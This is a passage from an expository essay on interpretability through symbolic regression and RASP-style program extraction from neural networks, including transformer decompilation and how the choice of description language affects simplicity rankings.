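IF(r > 2, 0.15rΔy + 0.19rΔx, 0) − 0.038.

The same operator also turned up in a failure. For a 1/r force in three dimensions, the unconstrained network gave

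(0.041 + m₂ × IF(Δz > 0, 0.021, 0.067))/r,

although the true force has no such switch. Including IF made the first law expressible, but it also gave the search a cheap way to patch a poor fit.

A small difference in score can also decide which formula is selected. For the inverse-square force in two dimensions, the scores calculated from the printed errors are 0.435 for a formula that contains only Δy and 0.416 for a longer one that also has the Δx term. The rule therefore selects the shorter formula, although the longer one expresses the law more completely and has an error nearly nine times smaller.

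Cranmer and colleagues also ran Eureqa directly on the raw data for a six-particle system, and it found nothing useful. They attribute this to the size of the search. If a law combines two functions and each has a billion candidates, a direct search has to cover 10¹⁸ combinations. A network that learns the two functions separately reduces this to two searches of a billion candidates each.

The next problem, predicting how much excess matter surrounds a clump of dark matter in a simulated universe, had no known answer. The extracted formula had an average error of 0.0882, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand. In a second run, the researchers withheld the densest 20% of the data. On that part, the network's error was 0.142 and the formula's was 0.0892. The lower error is a good result for astrophysics, but it also means that the formula and the network disagree there. The researchers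 had refitted the formula's constants to the simulation data, so it no longer strictly described the network.

Tan and colleagues repeated the particle experiments in two dimensions with SymTorch. Their library had +, −, ×, inverse, exp and log, where exp and log each had a complexity of 3. They added a training method that starts with 100 message components and gradually removes the least active ones. This method gave the correct form for all eight messages they examined, although some formulas lacked one of the two directions or contained a small extra constant.

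For the 1/r and 1/r² forces, the formulas leave out the mass of the particle that receives the message. The force on that particle is proportional to its mass, so its acceleration does not depend on that mass. The first MLP had apparently learned to output accelerations rather than forces, so the second had little left to compute. Formulas for the network's overall predictions could not have shown how the two MLPs divided the computation.

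Tan and colleagues also adapted the library to other tasks. They trained networks on ten data points from each of three physical systems and added cosine for the two whose solutions contain it. For a travelling wave, the search then returned sin(3.147x)·cos(2.105t), which has a complexity of 13. Without cosine, it could still have expressed cos(2.105t) as sin(2.105t + 1.571), which would have raised the complexity to 15.

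### Formulas for a language model's arithmetic

SymTorch also has a "model-agnostic" mode, which treats a whole model as a function of its inputs. Tan and colleagues asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to add pairs of three-digit numbers. They took the number from each reply and fitted a formula to the answers. They did the same for multiplication, temperature conversion and counting the 1s in a six-digit string.

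These searches used SymTorch's default operators: +, ×, inverse, sine and exponential. Sine and exponential cost 3, and in this experiment their arguments could only have complexity 1. The library has no remainder, rounding or operation on digits. For addition, the selected formula was

x₀ + x₁ × [1.07 + 1/(x₀ − 70.16) − ε × (x₁ + 1/(sin x₁ + 0.80))],

where ε is a small constant. The formula x₀ + x₁ was also on the Pareto front, but it had a lower score. The correct formulas for multiplication and temperature conversion were on their fronts too, and only counting lacked one. Tan and colleagues conclude that the model mostly gets these tasks right, with some systematic errors.

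The formula for multiplication suggests a different reading of the extra terms:

x₁ × [x₀ + 1/(1.66 − 31.3 sin x₀)].

The fraction is tiny for most three-digit values of x₀ and stays below 4 in absolute value for all but four of them. At those four, x₀ = 132, 223, 842 and 933, the printed constants put the denominator within 0.004 of zero, so the fraction runs into the hundreds. The constants are rounded, so the exact values at these inputs are uncertain, but the sine clearly lets the formula single out a few inputs.

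This could happen in at least two ways. The model may have given wildly wrong answers for one or more of those inputs, in which case a spike in the right place would greatly reduce the loss. Or the sample may have included none of the four numbers, so nothing in the data ruled the spikes out. Either way, the sine need not reflect anything periodic in the model's arithmetic, since it is the only operator in the library that can easily pick out scattered integers. Asking the model to multiply by 132 and 223 would help settle the matter.

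These formulas describe the model's answers, including any mistakes in reading numbers out of its replies, and nobody compared them with its internal steps.

### Replacing layers with formulas

In another experiment, Tan and colleagues replaced entire MLP layers in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a language model with 28 such layers. Each layer takes in 1,536 numbers and returns 1,536, far too many for symbolic regression. They therefore used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most, to reduce the inputs to 32 numbers and the outputs to 8. They then fitted one formula to each of the eight outputs, again with the default operators.

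The damage is the rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The original model had a perplexity of 10.79. In the "compression only" column, the original MLP still runs, but its inputs and outputs are compressed.

| Layers replaced | Rise with compression only | Rise with compression and formulas | Rise with layers skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.451 | 0.444 | 0.565 |
| 4 | 2.955 | 2.547 | 3.815 |
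| 7 | 10.059 | 6.375 | 9.262 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that most of the rise in perplexity comes from the dimensions lost in compression, and that the formulas add little. This holds for most layers when they are tested one at a time, but in the second layer compression raised perplexity by 4.8 and the formulas raised it by 1,982.

The table is weaker evidence that the formulas describe the layers. Skipping the first chosen layer altogether worsens the result by only 0.565, so the formulas recover about a fifth of its contribution. When formulas replace four or seven layers, they do better than the original MLPs with the same compression. Exact copies of those MLPs would only have matched them, so the formulas must be computing something else. Their variables are also hard to interpret, because each is a weighted mixture of 1,536 activations.

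With four layers replaced, the model ran 9.8% faster and used 10.7% less memory. Tan and colleagues list the fixed operator set as a limitation, since the most compact description of a layer may need an operator that the set lacks.

### Five gravitational laws from one model

Symbolic regression can also provide evidence that a network has not learned a law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to output the strength of the gravitational force on a planet, and used PySR to express its force predictions in terms of the two masses and the distance between them.

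The operator library contained +, ×, sine, cosine, exponential and inverse, and formulas could have up to 20 nodes. Newton's law, a constant times m₁m₂/r², needs about ten. The researchers ran the search on five random samples of 1,000 predictions and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's law. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and another to sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). As a control, they ran the same search on predictions from a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, and it recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

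The control indicates that PySR would very probably have found Newton's law if the transformer's predictions had followed it closely, so the library and the search are unlikely to explain the failure.

Vafa and colleagues go further and write that the transformer extrapolates "as if it constructs different laws for each sample". The five formulas are weak evidence for that. All the samples came from one fine-tuned model and one test set, so a single function produced all the predictions. If no short formula built from the library fits that function, many will fit about equally badly, and a new random sample can easily change which one the search selects. Three of the five formulas are a cosine applied to a sine or cosine, so they vary by less than a factor of two, while 1/r² alone varies by a factor of almost 20,000 between the smallest and largest orbits in the simulation. The paper doesn't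 report how well the five formulas fit.

The choice of variables also limits the result. The transformer received only positions, and a light planet's orbit reveals almost nothing about its mass. To compensate, the researchers included two labelled points from each test orbit in the training data, but the control method received the masses directly. They also trained a new model on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, whose motion reveals more about both masses. The search on its predictions returned m₁/exp(r), which is still wrong. If either model relied on another quantity, such as a planet's speed, a search limited to masses and distance could not have found it.

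Vafa and colleagues also ran a test that does not depend on an operator library. They fine-tuned the original transformer on 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of the true masses, positions and velocities. The fine-tuned transformer often made different predictions for nearly identical physical states and similar predictions for very different ones. This result is better evidence than the five formulas for their main conclusion, that the model did not generalise in a Newtonian way.

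## Program languages modelled on the transformer

The formulas in the last section turn a fixed list of numbers into an output. A transformer takes a sequence of any length and moves information between its positions, which is hard to describe with +, × and sine. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a language that suits transformers better because its operations mirror their parts.

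### Select, aggregate and element-wise operations

A RASP program starts with two sequences, the tokens and their positions, counted from 0. An element-wise operation applies a function at each position separately, as an MLP layer does. A select operation compares every pair of positions by a rule such as "same token" and records which pairs satisfy it. This record corresponds to an attention pattern. For each position, an aggregate operation then averages the values at the selected positions. A select and an aggregate together make an attention head. RASP has no loops that depend on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

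Two lines are enough to reverse a string:

```
flip = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

For "hey", length − indices − 1 gives 2, 1 and 0, so the first position selects the last token, the middle position selects itself, and the last position selects the first token. The result is "yeh". The program computes the length by averaging a sequence that is 1 at position 0 and 0 elsewhere, which gives 1/n, and then inverting the result. This takes its own attention head, so the whole program needs two layers.

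Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of the sizes their programs required. Two-layer networks learned to reverse strings with an average accuracy of 99.9%, while one-layer networks reached only 23.1%. In one trained network, the second head matched the flip step, but the first gave more attention to the last position instead of spreading it evenly, so the network apparently computed the length in another way. The sorting program also needs two layers, yet one-layer networks sorted with 99.0% accuracy. They seem to have counted how often each token occurs and used the counts to produce the sorted order, which works when there are few possible tokens.

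RASP puts almost no limit on element-wise operations, since a large enough MLP can approximate nearly any function. A program can therefore look short because one of these operations performs the hardest part of the computation.

Later dialects of RASP changed the set of operations. RASP-L, from *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), has aggregations that return the largest or smallest selected value. C-RASP works only with counts and true-or-false values.

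### From programs to networks

Tracr, a compiler by Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), turns RASP programs into transformer weights. It gives each variable its own dimensions of the residual stream and builds lookup tables for many element-wise operations. It leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step in ordinary transformers. Researchers know which program a compiled network runs, so they can use the network to check an extraction method.

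A RASP program does not fully determine how a network represents information. Lindner and colleagues compressed a compiled sorting network into fewer dimensions and trained the compression to preserve the final outputs and the output of every layer. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but the similarity between its layer outputs and the originals stayed around 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The original network stored each token's target position as a list of zeros with a single 1, and the compressed network seemed to store it as one number, although both fit the same four-line RASP program.

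Different programs can also produce the same behaviour. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six RASP programs that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. Four sort the numbers first and two count them. They compiled all six and made 100 variants of each network, every one at least 96% accurate. They then used the networks' internal activations to score how hard the programs were to tell apart. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting programs but only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the activations separated the two families even though the outputs did not.

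In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) trained networks that translate directly into Python. Each attention head reads one variable for each of its three inputs, and the main type of head copies from a single position. Each MLP is a lookup table. The Discrete Transformer has a similar design but uses real numbers.

These networks exceeded 99% accuracy on five of seven tasks with short inputs, but their programs could be long. One sorting program had about 300 lines, while Lindner and colleagues wrote a four-line version by hand. One head in the learned program checks for a 1 when filling early positions and for a 4 when filling later ones. If it finds that number, it makes the number more likely to be placed there. Friedman and colleagues attribute most of the failures to training, because they could write a perfect program in the same language for many of the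 tasks. Their method restricts what a network can express but does not penalise long programs.

The primitives also affected which tasks the networks learned well. Standard transformers did better than these networks on most tasks, but not on those that involve counting how often tokens occur. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the built-in counting operation gave their networks an advantage on those tasks.

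### Translating an ordinary transformer

Huang and colleagues work with small, normally trained transformers. Their RASP dialect, D-RASP, replaces RASP's yes-or-no selections with the weighted attention of a real transformer. It also allows any matrix in a select operation and any function in an element-wise operation.

The translation relies on the fact that a transformer adds its signals together. At the start, each position holds a token vector plus a position vector. Write t and p for the token and position as lists of zeros with a single 1, and E and P for the matrices that turn them into vectors. An attention head scores a pair of positions i and j with a learned matrix M, and the score expands into four terms:

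(Etᵢ + Ppᵢ)ᵀ M (Etⱼ + Ppⱼ) = tᵢᵀ(EᵀME)tⱼ + tᵢᵀ(EᵀMP)pⱼ + pᵢᵀ(PᵀME)tⱼ + pᵢᵀ(PᵀMP)pⱼ.

Each term becomes one select line. Unlike the original matrix M, EᵀME has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, so a reader can look up how strongly one token attends to another. The same expansion works in every later layer, and the result computes exactly what the transformer computes.

Layer normalisation prevents the sum from splitting into separate terms. It subtracts the mean from the vector at each position and divides by the standard deviation, which depends on all the signals in the vector at once. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that a constant can replace the standard deviation without much effect on the outputs. They cite work by Baroni and colleagues, who removed layer normalisation from language models with little loss. But those models needed fine-tuning first, and an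 extraction method has to describe the original network.

The full translation is enormous because every head makes a new copy of every existing variable. In a network with four layers of four heads, the two original variables become ten after the first set of heads. Huang and colleagues also split each MLP into one function per variable, which doubles the number to 20. Each layer multiplies the count by ten, so the fourth layer starts with 2,000 variables. Each of its four heads needs a select line for every pair of variables, and these lines make up 16 million of the complete program's 16,201,616.

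### Pruning the program

The researchers never write this program out in full. They first prune connections between whole components, then individual paths, and finally individual select lines. Each connection has a mask that training can switch off, in which case a constant usually takes its place. The training minimises

difference from the network's outputs + λ × number of connections kept.

Larger values of λ give shorter programs that match the network less well. Huang and colleagues try many values and choose the shortest program with a match accuracy of at least 90%.

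They then try to replace the program's operations with primitives from a library, which has matrices for "same token", "previous position" and "attend equally to everything", and functions such as "leave unchanged" and "keep only the largest entry". They keep a replacement only if the program still behaves enough like the network. In the published programs, primitives replaced 34% of the select operations, 30% of the output projections and 19% of the MLP operations. To understand the remaining operations, a reader has to study heatmaps or sample inputs and outputs.

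For a matrix, "enough" means 95% of the pruned program's match accuracy, so the final program can fall below 90%. This happened twice. A program for three interleaved majority votes fell from 92% to 80%, and one for counting fell from 94% to 86%. For each task, a network with a different architecture gave a program that stayed above 90%.

The researchers also retrain any matrix that no primitive fits, pushing its entries towards zeros and whole numbers. This step uses the original task loss, which rewards correct answers rather than agreement with the network. It could therefore pull a program towards the right algorithm, although they stop if that agreement drops too far.

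### Three extracted programs

The simplest example finds the most frequent letter in a string. Huang and colleagues started from two networks, one with a single layer and one with four. Their full translations into D-RASP have 56 and 16,201,616 lines, and pruning reduced both to the same three lines. The first line averages the tokens seen so far, which gives the share of each letter. The second uses each letter's share as its score, and the third turns the scores into a prediction. Pruning ten more one-layer networks with different random seeds produced seven different graphs but only one program, because a D-RASP program does not specify which head performs each operation.

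The second example copies a list of numbers that contains no repeats. Suppose the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the network has just written 23. The first head has stored, at each position, the token that came before it, so the position of the 6 holds a 23. The second head finds the position whose stored token equals the current one and copies that position's own token, 6. The copying starts and stops through special rules for the markers around the list. This mechanism is known as an induction head, which Olsson and colleagues described in language models in 2022. Every operation in this program matched a library primitive.

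A harder version allows repeated tokens as long as no pair of neighbours repeats. Partway through training, the program extracted from one network makes two separate comparisons and adds their scores. After more training, the program extracted from the same network first merges three tokens into a single variable with a value for every possible triple. Huang and colleagues conclude that the mechanism kept changing after performance had levelled off. But the library may exaggerate the change, because it offers only two primitives for a function of several inputs, "keep one input" and "form all combinations". Any joint use of the three tokens would probably be expressed as the second.

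In the third example, the network sorts a list by writing one number at a time. A select operation gives the most weight to numbers slightly larger than the current one, an aggregate collects them, and an MLP picks the strongest candidate. No primitive fitted this MLP, so the researchers interpreted it by hand from sample inputs and outputs. They found that when no larger number exists, the attention spreads out, and the MLP also turns this flat pattern into the signal to stop. The primitive that keeps only the largest entry has no rule for flat patterns, which may be why it did not fit.

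Sorting appears in all four of these projects, with different results:

| Source | Procedure | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Lindner and colleagues, written by hand | count the smaller tokens, then move each token to that position | 4 lines |
| Weiss and colleagues, trained one-layer networks | probably count how often each token occurs | no program extracted |
| Friedman and colleagues, extracted | many rules for particular tokens and positions | about 300 lines |
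| Huang and colleagues, extracted | find the next larger number | 5 lines |

The task format explains part of the difference. A network that writes one number at a time can step from each number to the next, while the other networks produce all positions at once. The line counts are also not directly comparable, because the select operation in the five-line program contains a learned matrix with a row and a column for each of 150 numbers, and the line count does not include its roughly 22,500 entries.

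### Short programs and longer inputs

A RASP program works the same way on ten tokens as on a hundred. This motivates a conjecture, which Huang and colleagues trace to *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, that a transformer trained on short inputs will also handle longer ones if the task has a short RASP program. If such a network succeeds because it runs the short program, it should be possible to extract that program.

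Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. Networks generalised on eight of 11 algorithmic tasks, and the method extracted a program for all eight. Networks also generalised on 14 of 17 formal languages, where the task is to list the symbols that may come next, and the method worked for nine of those. The method failed on every network in this main set that did not generalise.

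Three of the nine successful language programs use no attention, because the current symbol or a constant determines what may follow. The researchers kept the network that generalised best for each task, so eight out of eight is a best case. When they trained ten networks with new seeds for the counting task, only one generalised, and the method could decompile only one.

Generalising and being decompilable are also less closely linked in the new seeds, though they still go together in most cases. Across 80 networks on the eight algorithmic tasks, 56 generalised and 56 could be decompiled, but they were not all the same networks. The method decompiled two of the ten networks for interleaved majority votes, although none of the ten had generalised. All ten networks for copying with unique pairs generalised, but the method decompiled only seven. Some of these mismatches may be near misses,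 since both labels depend on a 90% cutoff.

### What a failed extraction means

Huang and colleagues think their method failed on networks that did not generalise because those networks probably rely on tangled heuristics, so there is no short program to find. Alternatively, some of these networks may run a simple algorithm that does not fit the method's assumptions or its language.

The five formal languages on which networks generalised but extraction failed are a good place to compare these explanations. All five networks were 100% accurate on the longest inputs, and all five failed the layer-normalisation assumption. The languages themselves are not the problem, because each has a short D-RASP program, at least up to a fixed maximum length:

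| Language | A short program |
|---|---|
| Brackets nested at most three deep | compare the numbers of opening and closing brackets |
| Strings without 000 | check the last two symbols |
| Repetitions of "aaaa" | check whether the distance from the start is a multiple of 4 |
| Repetitions of "abab" | use the distance from the start, modulo 4 |
| Strings of 0, 1 and 2 whose last symbol other than 2 is a 0 | attend to the latest symbol that is not a 2 |

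In the bracket case, the method succeeded for depths of two, four and 12. The program for depth four subtracts the share of closing brackets from the share of opening ones. The marker at the start of the string occurs once, so its share serves as the unit. An opening bracket may follow if the difference is less than four units, a closing bracket may follow if it is above zero, and the string may end if it is zero. Changing the four to a three gives a program for depth three.

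Huang and colleagues note that C-RASP cannot express the last language in the table and that their failure on it fits this prediction. But D-RASP is more expressive than C-RASP when it can use positions. A select operation that strongly favours later positions and excludes every 2 finds the right symbol, and one more line determines whether the string may end.

Although a short program exists, these five networks may not use it. They may compute the answer in some other way, or they may run a simple program that depends on layer normalisation, for instance to amplify a difference between two shares that shrinks as the string gets longer. The experiment can't distinguish these cases, because replacing layer normalisation with a constant breaks the network early in the search for a short program. D-RASP could express the normalisation as an element-wise operation, but its output would be a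 vector without token or position labels, and the program would lose much of its readability.

The evidence on the networks that failed to generalise is mixed. Some had not even learned their task. The addition network got only 50% of training-length inputs right, and the parity network 94%, so their lack of a clean algorithm is unsurprising.

Six other networks were nearly perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens but failed on longer ones. Huang and colleagues repeated the extraction on these networks with inputs of at most 50 tokens, so that the program no longer had to reproduce the network's mistakes on longer inputs. Three of the six became decompilable. For these three, the first extraction's failure showed only that no short program also covered the errors, not that the network lacked a simple algorithm for the inputs it handled well. The short-input programs do not explain those errors,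 since their outputs differ from the network's on longer inputs.

The other three still failed, and with constant normalisation their match accuracy was close to zero. Huang and colleagues conclude that their mechanisms are complex even on short inputs. They also pruned the networks that failed the assumption while keeping the original layer normalisation, and most still needed many connections. This gives the conclusion some support that does not depend on the assumption, but counting connections between components would also make a simple computation spread over many heads look complex.

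Training the same set of networks without layer normalisation would be a more direct test. The translation would be exact for every network, so a failure to find a short program could no longer be due to the assumption. If nearly all the networks that generalise could then be decompiled and the others still could not, Huang and colleagues' preferred explanation would be much stronger.

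## Why description length depends on the language

Huang and colleagues measured programs in lines, and PySR measures formulas in nodes. Adding an operation to the language can change either count. Kolmogorov complexity, a more general measure of length, hardly depends on the language when descriptions are very long, but extracted programs are usually short enough that the language still matters.

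### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, such as a lookup table written as a string of bits, is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Write K_A(x) for the length in bits of the shortest program for x in language A. A language is universal if it can express every computable procedure, as Python can with unlimited memory. The invariance theorem states that for any two universal languages A and B there is a constant c such that, for every x,

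|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c.

The proof uses an interpreter for B written in A. Putting this interpreter in front of the shortest B program for x gives an A program for x that is longer only by the length of the interpreter. Swapping A and B proves the other direction, so c is the length of the longer of the two interpreters.

The constant hardly matters if the shortest program for x has millions of bits, but it can matter for short programs. For example, MIPS returned a 28-node formula for a XOR (b AND c). By the counting method explained below, that formula takes about 72 bits in a language with AND, OR and NOT, while the five-node version takes 14 bits once XOR is available. The theorem allows gaps much larger than these 58 or so bits, because even a compact interpreter can easily take hundreds of bits.

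Any single object can be made the simplest by choosing a suitable universal language. For example, given a universal language and a lookup table, we can define a new language in which the program "0" outputs the table and a program starting with "1" runs the rest of its text in the old language. The new language is still universal, but the table now has a one-bit program, and every other object's complexity has risen by at most one bit.

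Most extraction languages are not universal, so the invariance theorem doesn't cover them. A Boolean formula cannot contain an interpreter, or even define XOR once and reuse it, so the gap in description length between two formula languages can keep growing with the number of inputs. If XOR is a primitive, a formula for the parity of n bits needs each variable only once. V. M. Khrapchenko proved in 1971 that a formula using only AND, OR and NOT needs at least n² occurrences of variables. For 16 bits, that is at least 256 occurrences instead of 16.

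Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable, meaning no algorithm can find it for every object. Researchers therefore measure length in a restricted language they can search, and accept that the choice of language affects the result.

### Two-part description length

The minimum description length (MDL) principle extends the idea to descriptions that fit imperfectly. Suppose you want to send a table of data D to someone who knows your language. You can send a hypothesis H and then the corrections needed to recover D exactly. The total length is

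L(D) = L(H) + L(D | H),

and the principle selects the hypothesis with the smallest total. A formula that fits perfectly has no corrections, but it may be so long that a cruder formula with a few corrections is cheaper.

Choosing the hypothesis with the smallest total length, L(H) + L(D | H), is equivalent to choosing the most probable hypothesis given the data. This holds if each hypothesis has a prior probability of 2^(−L(H)), so that every extra bit halves the prior, and if L(D | H) is −log₂ of the probability of the data under H. Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, applies this equivalence to formulas and concludes that the penalty for structure can be replaced, as any prior can.

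The simplest way to count the bits in a formula is to assign every node the same number. If the language has n symbols, including the variables, choosing one takes log₂ n bits, so a formula with k nodes takes k log₂ n bits.

### Two formulas for one table

A table of the larger of two numbers x and y, each an integer from 0 to 7, has 64 three-bit entries, or 192 bits. One hypothesis is that the network averages the two numbers and adds half the distance between them. Another is that it starts with x and adds any excess of y over x. Both reproduce the table perfectly, so the comparison depends only on L(H), the length of the hypothesis.

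The first language has six symbols: x, y, +, −, abs and half. The second also has ReLU.

| Hypothesis | Without ReLU | With ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| average plus half the distance | half(x + y + abs(x − y)): 9 nodes, 23.3 bits | same formula: 9 nodes, 25.3 bits |
| x plus the excess of y | x + half((y − x) + abs(y − x)): 11 nodes, 28.4 bits | x + ReLU(y − x): 6 nodes, 16.8 bits |

For the same table and network, the prior favours the first hypothesis by 36 to 1 if the language lacks ReLU, and the second by 343 to 1 if the language includes it.

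The first formula does not use ReLU, but it still became two bits longer, because each node now has to distinguish seven symbols instead of six. In a library of 64 symbols, every node would take six bits, and the second formula would need 36 bits, more than it did before ReLU was added. This also changes the trade-off between simplicity and accuracy, because four extra nodes have to save at least 10.3 bits of corrections in the six-symbol language, but 24 bits in the 64-symbol one. A larger library can therefore lead the method to select a simpler, less accurate formula.

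The example doesn't count the length of ReLU's definition. If the sender must also define it, as half(z + abs(z)), the definition adds five nodes and the second hypothesis is back to 11 nodes, each of which takes slightly more bits to encode than before. A definition has to be reused to shorten the total description. A better argument for including ReLU here is that many networks compute it in a single step, which is evidence about the network in a way that brevity alone is not.

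### What a language can express and what it makes short

NAND, which gives 0 only when both inputs are 1, is enough to build every Boolean function. A NAND-only language can therefore express everything that a language with AND, OR and NOT can, but different functions have short formulas in each language. The table gives the shortest formulas for two variables.

| Function | NAND only | AND, OR, NOT | AND, OR, NOT, XOR |
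|---|---|---|---|
| a NAND b | 3 nodes, 4.8 bits | 4 nodes, 9.3 bits | 4 nodes, 10.3 bits |
| a AND b | 7 nodes, 11.1 bits | 3 nodes, 7.0 bits | 3 nodes, 7.8 bits |
| a XOR b | 11 nodes, 17.4 bits | 8 nodes, 18.6 bits | 3 nodes, 7.8 bits |

XOR takes more nodes to write with NAND alone than with AND, OR and NOT, but fewer bits, because each node is chosen from fewer symbols. Node counts from different languages are therefore not comparable.

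Most Boolean functions have long descriptions in every language. There are about 4.3 billion Boolean functions of five bits, but only about a million bit strings shorter than 20 bits. At most one function in 4,096 can therefore have a description that short, and the choice of primitives determines which functions do.

Continuous mathematics now has an operator much like NAND. Odrzywołek (2026), in *All elementary functions from a single operator*, showed that

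eml(x, y) = exp(x) − ln(y),

together with the constant 1, generates everything on a scientific calculator, including arithmetic, roots, trigonometric functions and π. For example, exp(x) = eml(x, 1) and ln(x) = eml(1, eml(eml(1, x), 1)). Some formulas pass through complex numbers on the way to a real answer.

In a follow-up, *Diversity of EML-type operators*, Odrzywołek (2026) notes that some mathematicians use "elementary" more broadly than it is used here, to include the roots of arbitrary polynomials. Eml does not give the roots of a general fifth-degree equation. The same paper cites proofs in the proof checker Lean that support the construction, though some of the trigonometric proofs use different expressions for different inputs. According to *Inexpressibility in Exp-Minus-Log* (2026), the operator can produce exactly the numbers obtainable from 1 by arithmetic, exponentials and logarithms.

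Odrzywołek searched for the shortest formulas in this language and found that exp(x) takes three nodes, ln(x) seven, x − y 11, x × y 17 and x + y 19. The search for π had reached 53 nodes without success. Since exp(exp(x)) takes five nodes and x + 1 takes 19, a method that penalised nodes in this language would rank exp(exp(x)) as simpler than x + 1, even though both languages can express both functions.

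The search must also be able to find a formula that the language can express. Odrzywołek trained trees of eml operators by gradient descent on data from known formulas. From random starting points, training recovered the formula in every run at depth 2, in about a quarter of runs at depths 3 and 4, and in none of 448 runs at depth 6. When training started from a slightly disturbed version of the correct tree, it recovered the formula every time, even at depth 6. Multiplication needs a tree of depth 8, which is deeper than the trees that training failed to find from random starting points.

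### Ranking every short formula

Failures like these make it hard to tell whether the search rejected the right formula for a simpler one or never tried it. *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira, 2022) removed this uncertainty by generating every one-variable formula with up to ten nodes from a library of eight symbols. This gave 5.2 million valid trees, which represented 134,234 distinct functions. On noiseless points from a bell curve, the method found the right formula. Only one of five other programs found it, in a needlessly long form, and PySR was among the four that missed it.

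The researchers rank the formulas by a two-part description length:

L(D) = −log(likelihood) + k log n + (cost of constants and parameters).

The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A parameter adds more to the description length if the data require it to be precise. The length is a single total for each formula, unlike PySR's score, which compares neighbouring formulas on the Pareto front.

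In Bartlett and colleagues' formula for description length, n is the number of different symbols an expression uses, not the number in the library. A larger library therefore doesn't lengthen the descriptions of existing expressions. Bartlett and colleagues acknowledge that a receiver would need to know which symbols are in use, and that they leave out the length this information would add.

Counting this way gives shorter descriptions to formulas that repeat symbols. The formula x^(x^x) has five nodes but only two distinct symbols, so its structure takes 5 log₂ 2 = 5 bits to describe. A straight line, θ₀x + θ₁, also has five nodes but at least four distinct symbols, so its structure takes at least 10 bits, not counting the values of its parameters.

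This preference showed up in a search for the expansion rate H of the universe as a function of x, where x is 1 plus the redshift, using 1,590 supernovae. The standard theory gives H² = θ₀ + θ₁x³, but H² = θ₀x^x ranked first. Desmond reports a margin of 4.91 nats, or odds of 136 to 1. The two formulas give almost the same values over the range of the data, so the shorter one ranks higher, and Desmond does not treat the result as evidence against the standard theory.

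The vocabulary also affected the ranking of the standard formula. The library had no whole numbers, so the program had to build x³ by multiplying three x's, which brought the formula to nine nodes. Replacing this with a seven-node version with 3 as an exponent moved the formula up slightly, to 34th place.

### Priors learned from known equations

Few physicists would expect x^x in a law of nature. A prior learned from existing equations can reflect such expectations. In *A Bayesian machine scientist*, Guimerà, Reichardt and colleagues (2020) learned a prior by counting how often each operator occurs in 4,080 mathematical expressions from Wikipedia. Their prior treats the operators in a formula as independent, so it assigns the same probability to sin(x) + sin(y) and sin(sin(x + y)), which contain the same symbols.

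Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2023), in *Priors For Symbolic Regression*, built a model in which each operator's probability depends on the operator above it in the expression tree. They trained it on 161 scientific equations, mostly from physics textbooks. If a combination never occurs in those equations, the model estimates its probability from the frequencies of its parts, so a new combination is unlikely but possible.

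Replacing k log n with this prior removed x^x from the top four formulas for the supernovae and raised the standard formula to fourth, 1.72 nats behind the winner. The standard formula was not among the 161 equations. But the prior also reflected notational conventions. It favored dividing by a parameter over multiplying by it, by 0.41 nats in one case, although both forms describe the same curves.

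On artificial benchmarks, the learned prior often did worse than k log n. For data from √x, k log n always selected the right formula, while the learned prior often ranked it third, probably because general powers are more common than square roots in the training equations. The learned prior needed fewer data points than k log n to identify 213.81(1 − e^(−0.547x)), a shape with many uses in science. *Symbolically regressing dark matter halo profiles using weak lensing* (2026) uses the same kind of prior, and gives x^(x^x) as an example of a formula that is fairly simple under k log n.

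A learned prior does not remove the effect of the library. *Optimal Inflationary Potentials* (2023) searched for the energy function behind cosmic inflation, a brief period of very rapid expansion in the early universe. There are effectively only three measurements to fit, so the prior has a lot of influence. Desmond compares two libraries, one with squares, cubes and square roots and the other with general powers:

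| Prior | Library with squares, cubes and roots | Library with general powers |
|---|---|---|
| k log n | exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))) | exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))) |
| learned from published theories of inflation | θ₀(θ₁ + (log φ)²) | θ₀φ^(θ₁/φ) |

The learned prior gave more plausible formulas, but different ones for the two libraries.

With enough data, the prior matters less. Guimerà and colleagues note that in their method, the prior's contribution is fixed while the evidence from the data keeps growing. But more data helps identify the right formula only if the language contains it and the other candidates make different predictions. They also consider data from a Bessel function, which their vocabulary lacks. The two formulas for the larger of x and y always make the same predictions, so more data can't distinguish them.

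### Goodman's "grue"

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same problem about ordinary language, most famously in a 1955 book. For some future date t, an object is "grue" if it is green and first observed before t, or if it is blue and not observed before t. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. The generalisations "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colours for emeralds first observed after t.

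As in the example with ReLU, each language makes its own primitives short. In English, "grue" is more complicated than "green" because its definition mentions a date. Goodman showed that this depends on the language by defining "bleen" as blue before t and green afterwards. For someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", "green" is the more complicated word, because it means grue before t and bleen afterwards.

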